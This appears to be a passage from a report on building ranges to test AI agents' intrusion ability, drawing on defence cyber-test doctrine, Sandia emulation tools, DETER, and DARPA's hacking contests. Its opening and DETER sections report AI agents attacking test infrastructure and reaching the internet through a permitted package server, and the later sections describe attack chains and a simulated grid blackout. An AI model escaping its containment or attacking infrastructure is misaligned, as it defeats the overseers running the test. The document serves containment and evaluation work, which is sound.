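Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents. OpenAI's experiments partly support them. Its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and supporting software. But a test of a model's full ability deliberately leaves such restraints off, so its safety depends much more on isolation and monitoring. An air gap is worth the delay when testing the full ability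 of the most capable models. A well-monitored sandbox with a filtered link is probably enough for weaker models or for tests that keep the usual safeguards on.

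## What does defence test doctrine offer AI intrusion assessment?

Test doctrine sets out in writing which attacks testers should run, who should run them and what they should record. The US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, publishes much of its doctrine. Its current manual for systems in development, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), took effect on 25 February 2026 and covers everything from early prototypes to systems already in service that have changed since their last test.

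### The test sequence

The department was adopting a six-phase approach to cyber testing by March 2016, when the National Cyber Range (2016) presented its lessons at a test conference. Four of the phases take place during development and two during operational testing.

| Phase | Who does the work | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the requirements | Cyber working group | Security requirements that a test can measure |
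| Characterise the attack surface | Cyber working group | A diagram of the ways in and the paths to critical parts |
| Find vulnerabilities cooperatively | Developmental testers, helped by the system's engineers | A list of confirmed weaknesses to fix |
| Attack in development | Developmental testers acting as an enemy | A record of attacks, detections and effects |
| Cooperative operational assessment | Operational testers, helped by the system's owners | Weaknesses in the system as its users will run it |
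| Adversarial operational assessment | A red team, against ordinary users and defenders | Evidence on whether the unit can do its job under attack |

The attack surface is every point where an attacker could reach the system, including network connections, radio links, suppliers and staff. Before signing any contract, the programme manager sets up the cyber working group, which maps these points. In cooperative tests, engineers give the testers designs and access to help them find as many weaknesses as possible. In adversarial tests, the testers try to use weaknesses to cause damage. A cooperative test might find forty flaws in a ship's network, and an adversarial test might then show that two of them together let an intruder switch off the radar.

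Developmental testing checks a system against its technical specification while engineers can still change the design. Operational testing checks whether ordinary users can carry out their mission with it. An intrusion detector could meet its specification by flagging 95 per cent of attacks and still fail in operation because staff can't keep up with its false alarms. A guidebook from the Department of Defense (2020) directs questions about the two kinds of testing to different offices. Under the 2026 manual, both kinds of testing can share an event, but each organisation sets its own objectives and evaluates the data independently. The government's developmental testing programme must finish verifying fixes before the last readiness review for operational testing.

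The manual describes developmental testing as a repeating cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting. Teams test, fix and retest, and they test a finished system again when its software changes or new attack techniques appear. Testers may come from the government, the developer or a third party, but they must be independent of the people building the system. A chief developmental tester approves the government's test plans, and government staff observe all the contractor's own cyber tests.

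The Department of War also sets out what the testers must record. Before the attack, they measure how the system normally performs and may search it for earlier intrusions. Afterwards, they report the exact versions and configuration, the attack techniques, the access gained, what the defenders detected and how well the system recovered. If they depart from the plan, they record the new conditions and the reason.

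Two of the manual's rules guard against flattering results. Planners may not leave out a component because they expect it to fail, and testers must run every planned test even when they already know of an unfixed weakness. An AI laboratory could apply the same principle by settling its list of tasks before it sees how the agent performs. It should still confirm beforehand that each task has a solution.

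Testers can also use a "white card" to skip part of an attack. If a red team can't get through the outer firewall, the organisers may grant it a foothold to see how the defenders respond to someone inside. The test report must state where the team used white cards, or readers might think it broke in unaided. The junior employee's password in the toy office is a white card, so an agent that uses it to take over the office has not shown that it could have obtained the password.

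### The cyber table top

Range time and skilled testers are scarce, so a programme needs a way to choose which attacks to test. One method is the cyber table top, a wargame played by discussion alone. *The DoD Cyber Table Top Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2019) describes a game in which one team talks through a military operation step by step, and an opposing team explains how it would use cyberattacks to disrupt the operation.

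Analysts then assess the attacks that came up and the harm each could do to the mission. According to the Department of Defense's *Cyber Table Top Methodology in Test and Evaluation*, the purpose is to help programmes allocate engineering and testing resources. In practice, analysts sort the attacks into those to test, those to analyse further and those to leave out. For a command system, the team might test an attack through a maintenance laptop, because it is likely and easy to stage. It might ask engineers to analyse a tampered chip from a supplier, which would be slow and expensive to reproduce. It might leave out an attack that depends on breaking modern encryption.

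The 2019 guidebook called the table top "lightweight". The Department of War's *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) calls it a focused assessment of cyber risk to the mission, which is closer to its role in the 2026 manual. The manual requires every programme to assess how cyberattacks could affect its mission and offers the table top as one method. Whatever the method, the assessment must include a wargame with attackers, defenders, operators and design engineers. Its results should "inform, and not limit" later testing, so testers can still try attacks that the players dismissed or didn't think of.

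That freedom matters more with an AI agent, because tabletop players can only consider attacks they think of. A tabletop exercise would still be a cheap check on containment before an AI test. One team would describe the planned test, and the other would work out what an agent could do with each service it can reach. Such a session might catch weaknesses like OpenAI's package server, which connected the agents' sandboxes to the internet.

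### Lessons from the National Cyber Range

The range's staff based their 2016 "Top 10" presentation of lessons learned on work with testing and training customers, and Christensen gave a talk on the same lessons at a computer security conference. He started from the principle that security cannot be an afterthought. Programmes that accepted this were changing how they planned and paid for testing, and many wanted it as a service, with the people and equipment supplied. FCW's *Tabletop exercises a useful tool in cybersecurity testing* (2016) reports a related argument he made that May. He said early testing reduces "technical debt", the future cost of repairing problems built in at the start, though he admitted that there is "never enough time to do it right".

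An AI developer has a similar reason to test early. If it first measures a model's intrusion ability a week before release and the result is worrying, it must either delay the release or rush its safeguards. Testing earlier versions would give it time to prepare better security and restrict access.

Christensen also told his audience to focus on the mission, which FCW reports he considered integral to an agency's security goals. AI tests often score an agent by whether it reaches a marked file or an administrator's account. These measures are convenient, but they don't show how much harm an intrusion would do. Taking over a spare workstation harms a company far less than stopping its payroll or destroying its backups. A range can measure some of this harm directly if it runs the payroll software and checks whether staff can still use it.

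Starting small is good practice in both defence testing and AI intrusion testing. Defence testers work up from components to whole systems, and an AI laboratory could likewise begin with one machine, then two connected machines, then the whole office network. A tester can usually find out why an agent failed on one machine by reading a short log, whereas a failure after 500 steps across twelve machines could have many causes.

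Tamburello valued reusable content because it saves work, and a standard office network also lets testers compare one model with the next. But reuse needs more care in AI testing, because a model may have seen the network or its solution during training if anyone has published them. The laboratory could reuse the machine images and traffic generator but change the names, passwords and layout. It could also keep one unchanged version private for comparisons over time.

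Automated verification soon saves time when a test has many runs. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to confirm that one copy of the office works, checking it before each of 200 runs takes 50 hours. A script can do the same check every time and save the result with the run's records. The 2026 manual encourages automated scripts for finding known weaknesses in the system under test, though an AI test would use them to confirm that the intended weaknesses are still there.

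### Threat-representative attackers and certified red teams

The 2026 manual requires defence testers to use the tactics and techniques of real threat actors, taken from public, commercial and government intelligence. Their plan must cover both the enemy's most likely course of action and its most dangerous one. The test report then states how closely the test represented the threat.

Much of the intelligence comes from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Under the Department of Defense instruction *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), the agency studies foreign attackers, writes a profile of each relevant one, and then sends reports on their abilities and techniques to the heads of the red teams. A red team imitating a particular foreign service would avoid a clever technique if no evidence suggested that the service could use it.

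According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the instruction defines a red team as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack capabilities. Authorisation has two stages. The National Security Agency (NSA) first evaluates the team against a handbook and scoring metrics, checking that it can imitate an adversary and can work across the department's networks with minimal risk. If the team passes, the NSA certifies it and recommends it to US Cyber Command, which decides whether to accredit it. The NSA reviews its standards at least once a year. Certified teams test new systems, assess networks in use and act as the adversary in exercises.

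Certification matters most on live networks, where a careless team could break something important or trigger a response meant for a real attack. Under the Department of War's manual, a developmental test on a closed range needs neither a certified red team nor the usual authorisations to test or operate a system. An AI agent could therefore probably act as the attacker in such a test before anyone has worked out how to certify it.

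Certifying an agent for live networks would be much harder. The NSA assesses people who can explain their decisions, follow rules of engagement and change little from month to month. An agent's behaviour can change when its developer updates the model or its operators add a tool. Certifiers would have to approve a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and monitoring, and reassess it after any significant change. It would be simpler to treat the agent as one of a certified team's tools, with a human approving its actions. That would suit a defence test, but it would not measure what the agent can do alone.

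### The sequence applied to an AI agent

Suppose a laboratory suspects that its new agent could take over a company network. It tests the agent in the toy office and adds a payroll program so that the office has some work to do.

Understanding the requirements means turning the suspicion into a written question with a measurable threshold. The testers decide that the agent will start with a junior employee's password and that "taking over" means gaining control of the domain controller. They allow eight hours and a fixed amount of model output, with no human help. They also decide in advance what success rate would lead the laboratory to restrict access to the model.

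To characterise the attack surface, the testers draw a diagram of the office's machines, accounts and permissions and mark every route they know from the employee's workstation to the domain controller. They draw a second diagram of the test equipment, including the link to the model and the scoring program, and run a tabletop exercise on it. This phase produces the two diagrams and a list of which attacks to test, analyse or leave out.

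In the cooperative developmental phase, engineers confirm that the planned weaknesses exist and run a scripted attack along one route. The agent then attempts each step separately with the documentation in hand, and a white card puts it in position for the next step. Suppose it finds an administrator's password in 90 per cent of attempts, uses it to reach the server network in 50 per cent, and takes the domain controller from there in 40 per cent. Multiplying the three gives an estimate of 18 per cent for the whole attack:

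0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18

This estimate assumes that a white card leaves the agent in the same position as if it had succeeded on its own. In a full attack, the agent might reach a step with most of its budget gone, or with useful notes from earlier machines, so the estimate could be too high or too low. The separate results still show which step is hardest. The phase produces a verified network and a success rate for each step.

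The adversarial developmental phase removes all the hints and white cards except the first password. The agent attempts the whole attack while sensors record it, and nobody tries to stop it. The testers count the takeovers and note where each failed run ended. If many runs fail because a tool crashes, they repair the tool and start a new set of runs, keeping the old results separate. The phase produces a takeover rate for one version of the agent on an undefended office network.

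The cooperative operational assessment moves to a more realistic mock company, with simulated staff, ordinary security software and human defenders who manage that software. The defenders know about the test and help the testers trace which of the agent's actions raise an alert. The assessment produces a list of the agent's detectable actions and the remaining differences between the range and a real company.

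In the adversarial operational assessment, the defenders don't know when the agent will attack, and they try to remove it. The testers record how long detection takes, whether the agent gains control anyway and whether the company can still pay its staff. This gives a takeover rate against a working defence, which is much closer to the laboratory's original concern. It is also the hardest result to obtain, because the defenders need rest and learn from each attack.

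### Where the template breaks

Defence test doctrine assumes that the attacker's capabilities are already known. An AI intrusion test is meant to measure those capabilities, so several parts of the doctrine's test sequence don't work as intended.

In a defence programme, engineers close the holes that testers find and the testers attack again, so the network improves with each round. If an AI laboratory closed every hole that its agent found, a later agent would face a harder network, and nobody could tell whether a lower score came from the agent or the repairs. The laboratory therefore needs at least one network that it never changes, even to fix its flaws. It can fix faults in the test itself, such as a broken tool, but then it has to run the earlier agents again.

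An agent's ability also depends on its tools and how long it runs. The same model may fail with a command line and succeed with a good scanner, or fail in one hour and succeed in eight. Testing five versions with three sets of tools and four budgets produces 60 combinations, or 1,200 runs for one network at 20 runs each. The laboratory will have to leave some combinations out, and an agent that fails in those it tests might still succeed with better tools. The manual's requirement to record versions and configurations is useful here, provided testers apply it to the agent as strictly as to the network.

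If testers restrict the agent to techniques in a known enemy's intelligence profile, they learn how well it can copy that enemy but may miss the agent's best attack. An unrestricted test shows more of the agent's ability, but the attack may not resemble anything a real group would do. The laboratory might need both tests and should report their results separately.

Under the 2026 manual, new attack techniques and emerging threat capabilities are reasons to reassess a system, and planners must use the latest intelligence. A more capable AI agent would count as an emerging threat capability. But the reassessment tests whether the system still withstands attack, and intelligence staff are left to judge the attacker's ability.

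Recent guidance on AI mostly concerns AI inside the system under test. The Department of War tells working groups to include AI experts where appropriate and to consider poisoned training data, altered results and attempts to extract a model. These instructions help protect an AI component but give no method for measuring an AI attacker. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025), a webinar on the third version of the department's developmental guidebook, also starts with a system to defend, in this case a hypothetical emergency network. The guidebook uses threat assessments, among other inputs, to decide what to test.

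An AI assessment could supply one of those inputs. The manual divides threat intelligence into an adversary's capability, opportunity and intent, and a range test of an agent provides evidence only about capability. Planners for a defence system would still need intelligence on who could obtain the agent, what access they might have to the system and whether they would want to attack it.

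## How did US national laboratories emulate very large networks?

In 2009, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran more than a million virtual Linux machines at once, about 28 times the 40,000 nodes that the National Cyber Range later gave as its maximum. They did this by putting almost nothing on each machine. Because hardware is limited, builders of an emulated network have to trade the number of machines against how realistic each one is.

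### A million nearly empty machines

Sandia National Laboratories wanted to study botnets, networks of hijacked computers. A botnet can include a million machines all over the world, so researchers can rarely observe a whole one. Sandia's team ran 250 virtual machines on each of the 4,480 computers in its Thunderbird cluster, or 1.12 million in total. Each virtual machine ran a Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Ron Minnich, one of the researchers, said the previous limit was 20,000 virtual machines and hoped eventually to copy the network of a small nation.

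The demonstration showed that a cluster could run that many machines. In its announcement, Sandia did not report running a botnet on them or making any comparison with a real one. According to LinuxInsider's *1 Million Linux Kernels Booted for Vast Botnet Simulation*, the team hoped to add mail servers, web servers and simulated users in a later run of ten million kernels on a new supercomputer.

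### What fits in memory

Memory usually limits how many virtual machines a laboratory can run, because each one needs its own share. Suppose a laboratory has 48 servers with 500 GB of memory each. The newer Sandia servers used in *Virtually the Same* (Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues, 2019), a comparison of physical and virtual networks, had about that much. If each server needs 50 GB for its own operation, 450 GB per server remains for virtual machines.

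| Type of machine | Memory each | Machines per server | Machines on 48 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Linux kernel | 32 MB | about 14,000 | about 675,000 |
| Small Linux server | 2 GB | 225 | 10,800 |
| Windows desktop with office programs | 8 GB | 56 | 2,688 |

The 2 GB figure comes from the virtual machines that Crussell and colleagues used, and the other two are plausible assumptions. On these figures, one Windows desktop uses as much memory as 250 bare kernels. Each computer in Thunderbird would have needed 2,000 GB of memory to run 250 such desktops.

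The smaller number is the useful one for the toy office, because the 675,000 kernels would have no staff passwords to steal and no file server to open. The office's thirteen machines need 8 GB each, or 104 GB in total, so each server can hold four offices and the cluster can hold 192, almost enough for all 200 runs at once.

Identical virtual machines on the same server can share some memory. Sandia National Laboratories' *What is minimega?* describes how the laboratory's main emulation tool merges duplicate blocks of memory. If half of each desktop's memory were identical across all of them, a server could hold 111 desktops instead of 56. But their memory becomes less alike as people or agents use them, so the saving shrinks. A server loaded with too many desktops could run out of memory partway through a run and spoil the result.

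Processors also limited how many machines each server could emulate. Sandia's newer servers could each run 64 streams of instructions at once, roughly one for each of the 56 desktops. With 14,000 kernels, about 220 would share each stream, which works only if most of them are idle.

### minimega and its check against real machines

Sandia National Laboratories started minimega, a tool for managing virtual machines, in 2012 because its developers found existing tools slow and hard to modify, according to the lab's slides *minimega* (2016). A copy of minimega runs on every server in the cluster, and the copies exchange messages, so an operator can control them all from one place. Software switches label each packet with the number of its virtual network, which keeps many networks separate on the same cables.

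A helper program inside each virtual machine can run commands and move files without using the emulated network. Testers could use it to prepare a machine without adding traffic for an AI agent to notice. An agent that took over the machine might still find the helper program, so testers should remove it or shut it down before the attack.

The slides claim networks of "hundreds of thousands" of virtual machines, without naming a particular run. Sandia has published much better evidence on whether virtual machines behave like physical ones. Crussell and colleagues had one computer repeatedly request the same web page from another for 90 seconds. They ran this test ten times for each setting, first on physical machines and then on virtual ones. With 1 MB pages on an ordinary one-gigabit network, the physical pair completed 112 requests a second and the virtual pairs completed 113.

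With small pages, the physical pair handled 14,420 requests a second, while the virtual pair handled 13,590 with one type of virtual network card but only 6,476 with another. The slower card was minimega's default, and a fault in its driver sometimes stalled connections for 13 seconds or more. During such a stall, an agent's scanner with a five-second timeout would record a working server as unreachable.

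The experiment used one simple task and servers with plenty of spare capacity. The physical tests also ran on older computers than the virtual ones, so the hardware may explain some of the differences. The results are good evidence that ordinary software behaves realistically on minimega, but weaker evidence that exact timings are accurate. They provide little evidence of how a crowded cluster would perform. *Lessons Learned from 10k Experiments to Compare Virtual and Physical Testbeds*, by Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues, describes later tests with up to 80 pairs of machines, in which performance fell sooner than they expected. A laboratory should therefore treat the numbers in the memory table as upper limits.

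### Writing a network as a program

In minimega, a network is a list of commands. Part of a script for the toy office might read:

```
vm config memory 8192
vm config disk workstation.qc2
vm config net office
vm launch kvm desk[1-8]
vm config disk fileserver.qc2
vm launch kvm files
vm start all
```

The first three lines set a workstation's memory, disk image and network, and the fourth creates eight of these workstations. The next two create a file server with the same memory on the same network, and the last line starts all the machines. Running the script again with new names creates a second, separate office.

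Scripts like this become awkward for complicated networks, because the user has to list every connection of every machine. Kocoloski, Hussain and colleagues (2021) describe a simpler method in *Case Studies in Experiment Design on a minimega Based Network Emulation Testbed*. The user writes which pairs of machines to connect, and a compiler turns them into minimega commands. A separate file specifies which machines browse the web, send mail or stream video. With this method, the team completed nearly 800 runs in about three weeks while evaluating three systems for a DARPA programme. At that rate, 200 runs would take five or six days, although runs that give an agent an eight-hour budget might take longer.

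FIREWHEEL, another Sandia tool, builds networks from reusable parts. Sandia National Laboratories' *FIREWHEEL Experiments* describes a network as a graph whose points are machines and whose lines are connections. One part might create the office, another install payroll software, and a third give an administrator a weak password. The description also includes a schedule of changes to make inside each machine after it starts. FIREWHEEL then passes the description to minimega, currently the only supported way to run it. FIREWHEEL's documentation says it can build networks up to "Internet scale", but presents this as a design goal, not a measured result. Because minimega runs the machines, the evidence for how they behave comes from minimega. Users have to check for themselves that the graph resembles the network they want to copy.

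A script can rebuild the same network layout, but the machines will match only if the disk images, tool versions and virtual network cards are also the same. In a talk, Sandia researcher Tarman (2021) called for public repositories of network descriptions and control files, and for ways to measure how far results differ between platforms. An AI laboratory could start by storing a digital fingerprint of every disk image with its results.

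A range for AI intrusion testing would also need to check that nothing is left over from one run to the next. Crussell and colleagues ran more than 10,000 experiments and found several cases where minimega had not fully cleaned up after a run, and a rare crash in its traffic recorder. Earlier users had rarely seen these faults because they started a network only a handful of times. The team fixed the bugs and ran up to 16 experiments in parallel, each on its own three servers so that a crash in one could not stop the others.

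Rebuilding a network exactly matters more for AI testing than making it large, because two agents' scores are comparable only if both faced the same network. Building it from a written description also lets testers change one thing at a time. For example, they could remove a weak administrator password and see whether the agent finds another way in. Sandia researchers have built a way to freeze a whole running network, including packets in transit, and resume it repeatedly from the same moment. If testers also saved the agent's state, they could give it 20 attempts at the hardest step without repeating the hours before it.

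Network size matters for some questions, such as how fast a worm spreads or whether an agent can pick out one valuable machine among thousands. Few researchers seem to have needed large networks or had the resources to emulate them. Kocoloski and colleagues cite a finding that most experiments on emulation testbeds use fewer than three nodes, mainly because resources are limited.

### LARIAT's imitation staff and scripted attacks

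LARIAT grew out of DARPA's 1998 and 1999 tests of intrusion detectors. Evaluating one new detector well took about four months, according to Rossey, Cunningham and colleagues in *LARIAT*, so Lincoln Laboratory automated the work. The operator chooses a profile of traffic and attacks. The software then checks that the machines are reachable, resets their accounts and logs, runs the traffic and attacks, looks for evidence that each attack worked, and cleans up.

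To make the traffic realistic, the team recorded activity at a US military base and modelled how often people there started to browse, send mail or transfer files over the day, with separate models for managers, programmers and secretaries. One computer can respond at many network addresses, so a few machines imitated about 2,600 hosts on the outside internet and a small Air Force base with about 60 active hosts.

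This is a cheap way to fill a network, but most of those addresses have no separate computer behind them. An intruder could break into only the few real servers, and an AI agent that scanned the network might soon identify them. Rossey and colleagues took the traffic patterns from a real base but do not report whether a detector performed the same on LARIAT as on the base. They also acknowledge a shortage of realistic Windows traffic, which worried commercial vendors.

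LARIAT's attack scripts would suit AI testing better. Each script lists what it needs and what it provides, and the software chains the scripts together. If a scan fails, the steps that depend on it don't run. One scenario has 13 steps, from probing a web server to stealing the mail on an internal machine and creating a hidden administrator account. AI testers could use a chain like this as their scripted check before each run.

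### SCEPTRE and industrial systems

SCEPTRE connects an emulated control network to a simulation of the physical process, such as a power grid or a water treatment plant, because an attack on these systems matters for its physical effects. *SCEPTRE*, a Sandia report by Sahakian, Abate and colleagues (2025), describes how virtual controllers read voltages from the simulation and send commands back over a separate management network, which stands in for the wires to real sensors and switches. Users describe the machines in one file and the industrial details in another, and a program called phēnix prepares everything for minimega to run.

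The report's example is a fictional power company with four virtual controllers, one real Siemens controller, an operator's screen and an attacker. The Siemens controller accepts commands without a password. The attacker opens a circuit breaker, sets a generator to 50 megawatts and closes the breaker again, and the grid keeps running. When the attacker repeats this at 100 megawatts, more than the operator's screen allows, the grid blacks out. An AI test could score whether the attack causes a blackout.

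Most SCEPTRE models fit on one mid-sized server, and larger ones can spread over several. The simulation must run in real time because the controllers operate at normal speed. SCEPTRE's virtual controllers don't copy any one manufacturer's firmware, so an agent can't find flaws specific to a manufacturer unless the testers attach the real device.

Sandia uses industry-standard process simulators where it can, which helps with validation. But Sahakian and colleagues write that "much remains" to be done on validation and on measuring uncertainty. A simulated blackout in SCEPTRE is therefore good evidence that an attack path exists, but weaker evidence of how a particular grid would respond.

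### DETER's rules for risky experiments

DETER was a shared testbed run by universities, and its users wanted to release live malware on it, sometimes with a connection to the internet. It listed about 440 computers at three sites. Users reserved whole physical machines, which limited the scale but avoided many side effects of virtualisation. But the conflicting denial-of-service results from DETER and Emulab show that real hardware did not guarantee accuracy.

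DETER's most useful idea for AI testing is to divide safety restrictions between the experiment and the testbed. Wroclawski, Mirkovic and Faber propose this in *A Two-Constraint Approach to Risky Cybersecurity Experiment Management*, arguing that complete isolation rules out too much useful research. In their example, a worm deletes itself unless it receives a signal every 30 seconds, and the testbed stops that signal from leaving. A fast worm could still spread widely in 30 seconds, so they also limit it to one message per signal. It can then infect at most one generation of machines outside. This limit would ruin a study of how fast the worm spreads but not a study of how it chooses targets.

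An AI laboratory could likewise make the program that runs the agent stop whenever it loses a signal from the control network. Wroclawski and colleagues also rank the reasons to trust such a restriction. The weakest is the experimenter's belief that the code will behave as expected, which they would accept on its own only when the risk is very low. An instruction telling a model to stay inside the range provides only this weakest kind of assurance unless something else enforces it.

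Under DETERLab's *Risky Experiment Support*, users had to ask permission, declare what kind of malware they would run, and list the outside addresses they needed. Traffic then passed through a gateway with a firewall that users could not reconfigure. The gateway logged forbidden traffic but not traffic to approved addresses. An AI range should log both, since OpenAI's agents got out through a service they had permission to use.

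### Reuse or build anew

Anyone can download the Sandia tools. Sandia National Laboratories' *minimega* lists the program of that name under the GPL, which lets people use and change it but requires them to share the source code of any version they distribute. FIREWHEEL has the more permissive Apache licence, according to Sandia, and SCEPTRE is also open source. In 2009, by contrast, only US military users and some academic organisations could get LARIAT. DETERLab has marked its old guide as out of date and directs users to a newer platform.

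It is harder to establish whether the tools are still maintained in 2026. The SCEPTRE report dates from October 2025 and sets out future work. FIREWHEEL supports Python 3.13, which came out in October 2024, and Sandia National Laboratories' *minimega* (2024) is a version of the code from August 2024. All three Sandia tools appear to have had recent support, but a laboratory should check for current fixes before relying on them.

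There is also little evidence that AI agents have been used on these systems. Crussell, Kocoloski, Rossey and their colleagues describe no test with an AI agent as the attacker, which is unsurprising given when they wrote. The 2025 SCEPTRE report lists training, malware analysis and equipment testing among the tool's uses and describes no such test either, but it does not survey everyone who has used the tool.

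Reusing Sandia's tools is most attractive for industrial targets, because connecting controllers to a working model of a power grid takes specialist knowledge. Sandia has spent more than a decade on this, and an AI laboratory would struggle to build something comparable quickly. minimega is also a sensible base for running many copies of a network on private hardware, since Sandia has already fixed many of the faults that appear only after thousands of runs.

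The tools provide less of what a tester needs for an ordinary company network. LARIAT's published targets ran Windows 2000, Solaris 8 and Red Hat 7.0, and breaking into those is little evidence that an agent could break into a modern office network. Intruders now often attack the systems that manage logins across a whole company, or cloud services run by an outside provider. minimega can host a Windows login server, but somebody has to install it, fill it with believable accounts and keep it up to date. Cloud services are harder to reproduce because the provider's software usually isn't available to copy.

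The tools also take time to learn. Kocoloski and colleagues found minimega's commands too low-level for complex, repeated experiments and wrote their own layer on top of it. FIREWHEEL supplies such a layer, but Sandia National Laboratories warns that it is harder to install than a typical package. A laboratory that already has a working office range would probably gain little by moving it to minimega. It would do better to keep that range and add SCEPTRE for industrial tests, starting with the fictional power company, which Sandia designed for new users to reproduce.

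## What did DARPA's two contests for autonomous hacking systems measure?

DARPA's two public contests for autonomous hacking systems measured how well a system could find flaws in programs, prove that they were real and repair them without human help. Because machines did the hacking, the organisers had to solve several problems that AI testers now face. The Cyber Grand Challenge ended in August 2016, before language models could do such work. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran from 2023 to 2025 and was built around language models.

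### Seven machines in Las Vegas

More than 100 teams registered for the Cyber Grand Challenge. In the qualifying round in June 2015, their systems had 24 hours to analyse 131 previously unseen, deliberately flawed programs. Seven systems reached the final, held on 4 August 2016 alongside the hacking conference DEF CON. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the final, records 96 rounds in just over nine hours.

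Every system defended its own copies of the same network services and attacked its rivals' copies. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi et al., 2018) describes the contest from the third-placed team's perspective. DARPA gave each team 64 servers with 1,280 processor cores in total. An air gap separated the machines from their builders, who watched from near the stage.

The services ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA simplified for the contest. Programs use system calls to have the operating system do things such as send data or reserve memory. DECREE had only seven of these calls, compared with more than 300 in Linux, and this spared the teams months of tedious work. None of the seven could open a file or start another program. The organisers had the services written for the contest, so no competing system could have encountered their flaws before.

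An attacker could prove a flaw in two ways. It could crash the service while leaving agreed values in two processor registers, which stood in for running its own code on the victim. Or it could read four bytes from a protected page of memory, which stood in for stealing a secret. The contents of that page changed every time the service started, so an attacker could not reuse bytes from an earlier run.

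### How a good patch could lose points

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring they helped to design. For each service in each round, the formula was:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched service failed its tests or used too much time or memory. Security was 2 if no rival demonstrated a flaw in the service and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals whose copy of the service the system had successfully attacked, so succeeding against three of them gave 1.5. Without the availability score, a team could have protected every service by replacing it with a program that did nothing.

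DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* gives an approximate way to measure a patch's overhead. If the tests take 100 seconds of processor time on the original program and 120 on the patched one, the overhead is 20 per cent. The final ignored overheads up to 5 per cent and penalised larger ones. DARPA kept the exact conversion secret, so the example below assumes that a 20 per cent overhead cuts availability to 0.6. Installing a patch also took the service down for one round, and that round scored zero.

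The table gives the total for one service over ten rounds, assuming that the patch works and the system successfully attacks none of its rivals.

| Choice | If nobody can break the original | If a rival breaks the original every round |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the service alone | 10 × 2 = 20 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Install a patch with no overhead | 9 × 2 = 18 | 9 × 2 = 18 |
| Install a patch with 20 per cent overhead | 9 × 0.6 × 2 = 10.8 | 9 × 0.6 × 2 = 10.8 |

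The slow patch nearly halves the score of a service that was never in danger. Even when a rival attacks every round, applying the patch earns a score only slightly higher than doing nothing.

The qualifying round used a similar formula. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that one of the teams that crashed the most programs missed the final because its patches performed poorly. That description fits the security company Trail of Bits, which published *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015). Its system found flaws in 65 of the 131 programs and rewrote 94, but came ninth. Mechanical Phish crashed only 42 and protected 49, but its patches ran efficiently and it qualified.

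### Mayhem, and a machine that did nothing

DARPA (2016) awarded the $2 million first prize to Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure. Xandra came second and Mechanical Phish third.

Mayhem searched for flaws by fuzzing and symbolic execution. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and works out what value would send the program down a particular path. If a program continues only when a four-byte number has one exact value, a fuzzer choosing at random might need billions of attempts, but symbolic execution can often solve for the number directly. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) credits fuzzing with 67 per cent of the flaws Mayhem found and symbolic execution with the other 33 per cent. Brumley, who runs ForAllSecure, adds that symbolic execution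 often reached the promising code first and handed it to the fuzzer.

For defence, Mayhem rewrote the compiled programs directly, since it had no source code. It added general protections throughout a program and specific checks around any flaw it had found. It then replayed tests it had generated to measure each version's performance overhead, and sometimes kept the flawed original because the patch was too slow.

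*the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016), an independent analysis of data DARPA released, reports that Mayhem won even though it did nothing for about the last 30 rounds. It had been receiving data from the game too slowly. Mayhem finished with 270,042 points and Mechanical Phish with 254,452. fuzyll estimates that a machine that did nothing all day would have scored 258,500 and taken third place. This may be somewhat high, because an attack that failed against patched services might have worked on an unpatched one.

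The result makes sense because the attacks rarely worked. Price and colleagues report that the finalists proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 sets of programs, so teams that patched early usually lost points and gained nothing. The final therefore measured judgement about when to patch as much as skill at hacking. The organisers could have tested patches better by launching their own known attacks, as they had in the qualifying round.

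Mayhem then played against human teams in DEF CON's own contest and finished last of fifteen, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555.

### Real software and language models

AIxCC replaced the purpose-written services with real open-source software, such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers inserted new flaws modelled on old ones, so that a language model could not have memorised the answers. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final, though several of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

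Seven systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenge projects, the largest with 4.9 million lines of code. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Trail of Bits (2025), by then a finalist, notes that the rules prohibited human interaction. Each system's network was isolated but not air-gapped this time, so the system could reach the contest's own server, the software packages needed to build programs, and the language models.

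The finalists combined these models with older methods. All seven ran fuzzers, and most had a language model read the code and write small scripts that produced inputs in the right format. Five also had a model write inputs meant to trigger a crash, often after picking out suspicious code. Program analysis tools showed the model which parts of the code an input could reach. If an input failed to cause a crash, the fuzzer could alter it further. To repair a flaw, a model proposed a patch. The system then rebuilt the program and repeated the crashing input, and the model tried again if the program still crashed.

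Zhang and colleagues later ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in the C programs but only 4 of the 23 in the Java programs, whose inputs often have to follow strict formats. The contestants found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Zhang and colleagues credit this mainly to language models, which is plausible because one team used almost nothing but language models and basic fuzzing.

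A working proof of a flaw earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, with half as much for the latest submissions. Systems could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether a bug report was genuine. Correctly linking a proof, patch and report earned up to 7 more points, but a system could lose as many for a wrong link. If half of a system's submissions were wrong, it lost about 6 per cent of its score on that challenge. The organisers tested every patch against the proofs from all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only one input was likely to fail.

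### The August 2025 results

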